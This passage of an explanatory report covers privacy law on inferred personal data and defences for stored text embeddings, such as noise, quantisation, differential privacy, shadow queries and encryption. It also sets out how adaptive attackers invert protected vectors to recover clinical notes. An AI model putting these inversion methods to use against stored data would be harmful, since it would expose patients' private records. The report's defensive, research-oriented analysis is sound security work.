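In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a narrower test for personal data to the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, and it would not become so merely because a later recipient could. In February 2026 the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that this went further than the Court had. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council agree to it. It would help companies that lack the means to invert the embeddings they hold, but would do little for those that could buy access to the encoder.

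### How the law treats inferred facts

EU law also covers conclusions about people, whether or not they are correct. The GDPR protects data about especially sensitive subjects, such as health and sexual orientation, more strictly, and the Court of Justice has applied this protection to data that reveals such information only indirectly. In 2022 the court held that publishing the name of someone's partner could count as processing data about sexual orientation, because a reader could deduce it. In 2024 it held that an online order for a medicine sold only in pharmacies is health data, even though the customer may be buying it for somebody else.

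On that reasoning, a company that uses a model to infer diabetes from forum posts is processing health data and needs a legal ground to do so. The GDPR makes an exception for facts that people have manifestly made public themselves. That exception may cover someone who wrote "I have diabetes" on an open forum, but a person who only mentioned a low-sugar breakfast has a good argument that they never made the diagnosis public.

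The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information explicitly includes inferences drawn from other personal information to build a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see these inferences, even if the business derived them from public sources. That is hard to reconcile with the Inference Principle, according to which drawing a conclusion from legitimately obtained facts wrongs nobody.

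Under an amendment in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems that can output it. A vector that an inverter can turn back into a name seems to fit that description, though the amendment does not mention embeddings. The Act applies to businesses above a certain size, so it does not cover a private individual using a chatbot, and it leaves most medical records to separate health-privacy laws. Its right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person, so someone who discovers an unwelcome inference has a clearer right to see it than to have it erased.

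## Defences for stored and transmitted embeddings

The clinic can alter its vectors before storing or sending them, so that a thief or a curious host learns less from them. An alteration is useful only if search still finds the right notes and inversion fails even when the attacker knows about the alteration and has adapted to it.

If the clinic flips the sign of every number in its stored vectors and in each query, all the cosines stay the same, so search works as before. An inverter trained on ordinary vectors would produce nonsense, but an attacker who knows about the change can flip the signs back, and the inverter will then work as well as it did before. Testing with only the old inverter therefore cannot distinguish a real defence from this one.

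### Adding noise

Morris and colleagues tested the simplest defence, which stores

e + λε

instead of e. Here ε is a list of random numbers, one per entry, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ sets the size of the noise. They embedded texts of up to 32 tokens with GTR and ran vec2text for ten rounds. They measured search by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results.

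| λ | Search (nDCG@10) | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

These numbers come from the paper's appendix. According to the main text, λ = 0.1 preserves search and lowers BLEU by 10 per cent, but in the table this happens at 0.001, and search no longer works at 0.1.

The noise at λ = 0.01 hurts inversion much more than search because the two use the vector differently. For a query vector q of length 1, the similarity score becomes

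q · (e + λε) = q · e + λ(q · ε)

and q · ε is a single random number with a typical size of 1. The noise therefore shifts each score by only about 0.01. The inverter, however, reads all 768 entries, and the noise moves the vector as a whole by about λ√768, or 0.28, which is more than a quarter of its length if e has length 1.

Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five text collections and found the same pattern, with the best balance at λ = 0.01. Both teams used an inverter trained on clean vectors. Morris and colleagues warned that training with noise might make the attack more accurate.

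### Removing the noise again

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) tested an attacker who adapts to the noise. The attacker can query the encoder, but the service adds noise to every vector it returns.

Simply retraining vec2text on noisy vectors helps the attacker little. Wang and colleagues explain that the corrector compares the target vector with the vector of its latest guess, and both contain noise. The noise in their difference has a typical length of 0.39, compared with 0.28 if only one vector were noisy. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise stays the same size, so the corrector increasingly responds to noise.

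They therefore train a separate network, h, to clean the vectors first. The usual way would be to minimise ‖h(y) − z‖², where y is the noisy vector and z the clean one, but the attacker has no z. A result published by the statistician Charles Stein in 1981 provides a substitute with the same average value:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

Here σ is the size of the noise (λ in the earlier formula) and d is the number of entries. The divergence, div h(y), adds up how strongly each entry of the output responds to the corresponding entry of the input. The first term alone would reward a network for copying its input, noise included, and the second penalises copying. For a network that returns its input unchanged, the first term is 0 and the divergence is d, so the total is dσ², the average squared length of the noise that the network failed to remove.

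The attacker needs to know σ, but can estimate it to within about 1 per cent by embedding the same text ten times and measuring how much the results vary. The attacker trains h on noisy vectors alone, then trains an inverter on the cleaned vectors and their texts. The attacker then trains both together, so that h keeps the details the inverter needs. Finally, the attacker trains a corrector that compares cleaned versions of the target and the guess.

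The table shows the BLEU scores at σ = 0.01 for two open encoders, on texts of up to 32 tokens.

| Attack | GTR | GTE |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2text on clean vectors | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors, used on noisy ones | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Vec2text trained and used on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| Denoising attack on noisy vectors | 48.8 | 31.5 |

The denoising attack thus recovers 78 per cent of the clean score for GTR and 72 per cent for GTE. On medical exam questions, a kind of text not in its training data, it scored 49, compared with 17 for vec2text trained on noisy vectors and 67 for vec2text on clean ones. Doubling the noise to 0.02 without retraining the attack lowered its main GTR score only to 39.7. Before the joint training, h removed only 29 per cent of the squared error from GTR's vectors and 24 per cent from GTE's.

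Many real attackers would have an easier task. If the clinic uses a public encoder, or buys vectors from a vendor and adds the noise itself, an attacker can get clean vectors from the same encoder, add noise to them, and train h to recover the clean originals. The clinic should add noise only once per note. If it sent out the same vector 100 times with fresh noise each time, an attacker could cut the noise to a tenth by averaging the copies.

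### Rounding the numbers

Quantisation stores each entry with fewer digits. In the simpler of two 8-bit methods that Seputis and colleagues tested, the owner divides the range of the entries into equal steps and stores a whole number between −127 and 127:

stored value = round(127 × eᵢ / m)

where m is the size of the largest entry. If m is 0.127, for example, an entry of 0.0234 becomes 23, and the system later reads it as 0.023. This takes a quarter of the space of 32-bit numbers and leaves no noise level to tune.

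| Text collection | Search before | Search after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora (short questions) | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

The other method, which fits the steps between the smallest and largest entries, gave nearly identical results. Neither method changed search performance much, but the protection was uneven, and the attack's score on Quora fell by only a quarter.

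The large falls elsewhere are hard to explain. If a vector's largest entry is 0.2, rounding changes each entry by at most 0.0008. That is smaller than the typical change from noise at λ = 0.001, which reduced vec2text's BLEU score by only 10 per cent in the original study. Unless a few very large entries dominate GTR's vectors, something other than the size of the error must have contributed, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

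Seputis and colleagues did not retrain the inverter, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knows the rounding rule might recover some of the lost detail. This seems likely, since a rounded vector of 768 entries still holds 6,144 bits, far more than are needed to encode 32 tokens. Because the rule is fixed, an attacker with ordinary text–embedding pairs can round the embeddings and retrain the inverter on exactly the kind of vectors the defence produces. The attacker can still check a reconstruction by rounding its embedding in the same way and looking for an exact match with the stolen vector.

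### Differential privacy for a single vector

The clinic can also apply differential privacy to a note's own vector. If the outputs for any two notes had to be almost indistinguishable, the vectors would be useless for search. Metric differential privacy therefore relaxes the requirement according to how far apart the inputs are. A randomised algorithm M satisfies it if, for any two vectors u and u′ and any set S of outputs,

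Pr[M(u) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε × dist(u, u′)) × Pr[M(u′) ∈ S]

The parameter ε is now a rate per unit of distance. Suppose ε is 10 and changing "insulin" to "aspirin" moves Anna's vector by 0.1. The probability of any output then changes by a factor of at most e¹, or about 2.7, so an attacker can learn little about which drug the note names. For a note on another subject, at a distance of 1, the factor can reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the guarantee does little to hide the note's general subject.

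Kim and colleagues tested their Zero2Text attack against two such mechanisms on biomedical abstracts embedded with text-embedding-3-small. The Laplace mechanism adds noise with a random direction and an average length of d/ε, and the Purkayastha mechanism randomises the embedding's direction. The table gives ROUGE-L scores out of 100.

| ε/d | Average length of Laplace noise | Laplace | Purkayastha |
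|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 24.1 | 23.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 22.9 | 23.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 19.3 | 18.8 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 13.8 | 13.5 |

Only the strongest setting came close to halving the score. Kim and colleagues do not report how well search works at these settings, but noise of length 4 spread over 1,536 entries is about 0.1 per entry, the level at which search with GTR collapsed. Even then, the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. At ε/d = 0.25, ε is 384, so for two notes 0.1 apart the permitted factor is e^38.4, or about 5 × 10¹⁶.

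Zero2Text held up well against noise even though it has no mechanism for handling it, probably because it ranks sentences by similarity, as a search engine does. Noise that leaves search usable therefore also leaves the attack largely effective. However, ZSinvert also searches by similarity, and its BLEU was only about 1 when Wang and colleagues ran it on noisy vectors. They did not report its score on clean vectors in the same test, so the noise may not be the cause.

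### Protecting chosen facts

Spreading noise evenly across an embedding wastes much of it on harmless information. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes SPARSE, in which the owner first lists the words to protect, such as names or diseases. The program copies sentences containing these words and removes the words from the copies. It then learns a mask, which gives each entry of the vector a number mᵢ that is high if the entry helps to distinguish the two versions. A penalty keeps most of these numbers near zero.

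SPARSE then draws noise z with a probability proportional to

exp(−ε √(Σ zᵢ²/mᵢ))

after rescaling the mask so that its average is 1. Entries with a high mᵢ receive more noise. If the mask is 1.8 for one entry and 0.2 for another, the noise in the first is typically three times as large.

Tsai and colleagues measured leakage as the share of protected words that appear in the attacker's reconstruction. The table shows results for vec2text on financial questions embedded with GTR. Search scores are out of 100.

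| ε | Leakage, even noise | Leakage, SPARSE | Search, even noise | Search, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 77% | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| 20 | 56% | 53% | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| 10 | 35% | 32% | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 13% | 8% | 10.6 | 14.9 |

SPARSE is better in every row, but it still trades privacy against search quality. When search stays close to normal, more than half of the protected words leak. It did better on hospital notes, where at ε = 10 it cut disease leakage from 70 to 18 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for even noise. On another dataset, it leaked more than even noise at the three weakest settings.

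These values of ε can't be compared with those in the Zero2Text test. By the formula for even noise, ε = 10 would add noise about 77 times as long as a vector of length 1. That much noise would make search useless, so the experiments must use a different scale.

The researchers also tested SPARSE against GEIA and the 2020 method that predicts which words a text contains. On a dataset of short sentences, again at ε = 10, SPARSE cut vec2text's leakage from 60 to 19 per cent, GEIA's from 25 to 16 and the word predictor's from 53 to 30. The word predictor replaced vec2text as the strongest attack once the defence was applied, so testing a defence only against vec2text can make it look safer than it is.

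Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that facts the owner did not list get less protection. They add one millionth to each mᵢ to avoid dividing by zero, so an entry with a mask of zero gets almost no noise. For two notes that differ only in such entries, the guarantee's exponent is 1,000 times larger than with even noise.

Liu, Yao and colleagues, in *Eguard*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, replace random noise with a trained network that turns each vector e into a protected vector ê. They want to minimise the mutual information between ê and the text x,

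I(x, ê) = H(x) − H(x | ê)

where H(x) measures how uncertain someone is about the text, and H(x | ê) how uncertain they remain after seeing ê. Because this is impractical to compute for text, they replace x with a vector z from another model and train a further network to estimate I(z, ê). The protecting network then minimises

L = task loss + α × I(z, ê) + β × I(k, a)

The task loss keeps the vectors useful for a particular job, such as finding matching questions. The last term uses pairs of keywords k and their antonyms a to keep opposites such as "hot" and "cold" apart. The weights α and β set the balance between the terms.

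In the reported results with a T5 encoder, a GPT-2 inverter's token F1 on a question-matching dataset fell from 98 to 4 per cent, while task accuracy fell only from 96.9 to 96.7 per cent. On film reviews embedded with text-embedding-3-large, F1 fell from 84 to 4 per cent. Using Llama 2, Llama 3 or Gemma 2 as the inverter instead of GPT-2 made little difference.

Liu and colleagues describe Eguard as robust to adaptive attacks, but the tests in the conference paper don't vary what the attacker knows about the defence. They vary the inverter, the data and the damage to the vectors. An F1 of 4 per cent is suspiciously low for an attacker who has retrained on protected vectors, since guessing common words would probably do better. The training objective doesn't prove that Eguard is safe either, because the estimate of mutual information is a lower bound. A low value may mean only that the estimating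 network failed to detect a connection that an attacker could still find.

Eguard also keeps any information its task needs, so a clinic that trains it to find notes by diagnosis will get vectors from which an attacker can read diagnoses. Its 24-layer network has to process every query, and it made training up to 3.4 times as slow in the researchers' tests. When they trained it on one encoder and used it on another, both protection and accuracy dropped.

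### Storing questions instead of notes

A system can also avoid storing the note's vector at all. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, published in September 2026, propose storing the vectors of questions that the note could answer. Their method, SHAQ, works in four steps:

1. A language model writes many possible questions about each document.
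2. A clustering program sorts the questions into ten groups by meaning and picks one from each group.
3. The owner embeds these ten "shadow queries" and stores their vectors, in random order, in place of the document's vector.
4. The owner keeps a list of which question belongs to which document. When a user's query comes close to a stored question, the system looks up the document in this list.

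Feng and colleagues tested SHAQ against vec2text on GTR vectors, using ten text collections with documents cut to 32 tokens. They measured word overlap between the reconstruction and the document with ROUGE-1, which ranges from 0 to 1. The average was 0.91 without a defence, 0.40 with noise at 0.01 and 0.27 with SHAQ. An attacker who knew the method and tried to combine several questions about the same document reached 0.34.

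These scores probably do not mean that vec2text failed, because the shadow queries themselves have an average ROUGE-1 of about 0.28 with their documents. Even a perfect reconstruction of the stored questions would score no higher. The attacker may be recovering the questions almost intact, and a question such as "Why did Anna miss her insulin?" can reveal the most sensitive part of a note. A document's ten questions together contain about 65 per cent of its tokens on average, so much depends on keeping the attacker from getting the list that links them.

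Search quality (nDCG@10) stayed within 0.08 of the original on every collection, with the largest drop on ArguAna, from 0.41 to 0.34. The database needs ten vectors per document instead of one, and the owner has to run a large language model over the whole collection. SHAQ does not protect the user's own queries, which still reach the host as ordinary vectors.

Decoy queries make it harder for the host to tell what a user is searching for. A user can send, say, nine invented queries along with each real one, which makes the search take ten times as much computation. If the host cannot tell them apart, it has a one in ten chance of picking the real one. But someone who is ill tends to search for the same illness many times, and those repeated searches would stand out from random decoys.

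### Secret transformations

The owner could also apply a secret rule to every vector. One proposal is to multiply them all by a secret number, but as Feng and colleagues point out, rescaling the vectors to length 1 undoes this. A secret rotation is harder to undo and adds almost no overhead. It preserves the cosine between any two vectors, so search works exactly as before if the owner rotates the queries too. For example, rotating (3, 4) and (4, 3) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), and their cosine is still 0.96.

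The rotation also preserves the similarities between notes, so the host can still see which patients have similar records. An attacker with known texts and their rotated vectors can work out the rotation by the same least-squares method that defeats the linear watermark. For vectors of 768 entries, 768 independent pairs determine it. An attacker with many vectors but no pairs could try vec2vec. A rotation is therefore useful mainly against an attacker who has only a small collection of vectors.

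### Encrypted search and trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A user encrypts each entry qᵢ of a query, and the host multiplies it by the matching entry eᵢ of a stored vector and adds up the products. The result is an encrypted similarity score that only the user can read. If the stored vectors are unencrypted, this hides the query but not the notes they encode. Hiding both requires encrypting the stored vectors too, which takes more computation. Donggyu Kim, Garam Lee and Sungwoo Oh proposed a scheme of this kind for text embeddings in 2022, but Morris and colleagues note that it was designed with only a simple word-set attack in mind.

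Calculations on encrypted numbers are far slower than ordinary ones. Encryption also makes it harder to use an index, which speeds up search in an ordinary vector database by skipping most of the vectors. A host that can't see which vectors are close to the query has to calculate a score for all of them, or else learn which part of the collection the user is interested in.

Some information leaks even if the encryption is perfect. If the user fetches the best-matching note from the same host with an ordinary request, the host learns which note it was. The scores can also expose the notes to the user. Each exact score gives one equation for the 768 unknown entries of a stored vector, so 768 suitable queries are enough to recover the whole vector, which the user could then invert. The system should therefore return only the best matches, without exact scores.

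Trusted hardware keeps data encrypted until it reaches a protected area of the processor, which the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The search runs there on decrypted embeddings, so it is much faster than a search under homomorphic encryption, but the clinic has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program that runs in the protected area. The timing of the search and its pattern of memory use may still reveal something about the query.

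### Access control, deletion and storing less

Morris and colleagues conclude that embeddings need the same precautions as the text they encode, and Tsai and colleagues warn against treating altered vectors as a substitute for access controls. These precautions don't depend on how good the attacker's inverter is, and several also protect the text stored beside the vectors.

| Measure | Whom it stops | Whom it does not stop |
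|---|---|---|
| Passwords and separate permissions for each group of users | Anonymous visitors and other customers | The host, or an intruder with an administrator's credentials |
| Encrypting backups and keeping the key elsewhere | A thief with a copied backup | An intruder in the running system |
| Running the encoder and database on the clinic's own computers | An outside host or vendor | An intruder in the clinic's network |
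| Deleting vectors that are no longer needed | A later thief | Anyone who has already copied them |
| Not storing vectors | A thief looking for a database of vectors | Whoever computes the embeddings and so sees the text |

None of these measures helps against someone who analyses public posts. The only protection against such analysis is to write less or to change the text before publishing it.

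For a small collection, it can be practical not to store vectors. Embedding 10,000 notes of 70 tokens each with text-embedding-3-small costs about 1.4 cents, so the clinic could afford to recompute the vectors at the start of each working day, keep them in memory and discard them in the evening. With an outside vendor, this would mean sending out every note again each day, so an encoder on the clinic's own computers would be safer. Keyword search needs no embeddings, but it would miss notes that describe the same symptom in different words.

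A query's vector is even easier to discard, because the system needs it only until the search finishes. Deleting it right after the search protects doctors' and patients' queries from later thieves, but not from a host that makes its own copy. For stored notes, the clinic has to delete the vectors in backups, caches and logs as well as those in the main database. If Anna asks the clinic to erase her record and it deletes only the text, someone may still be able to recover her note from any remaining vector.
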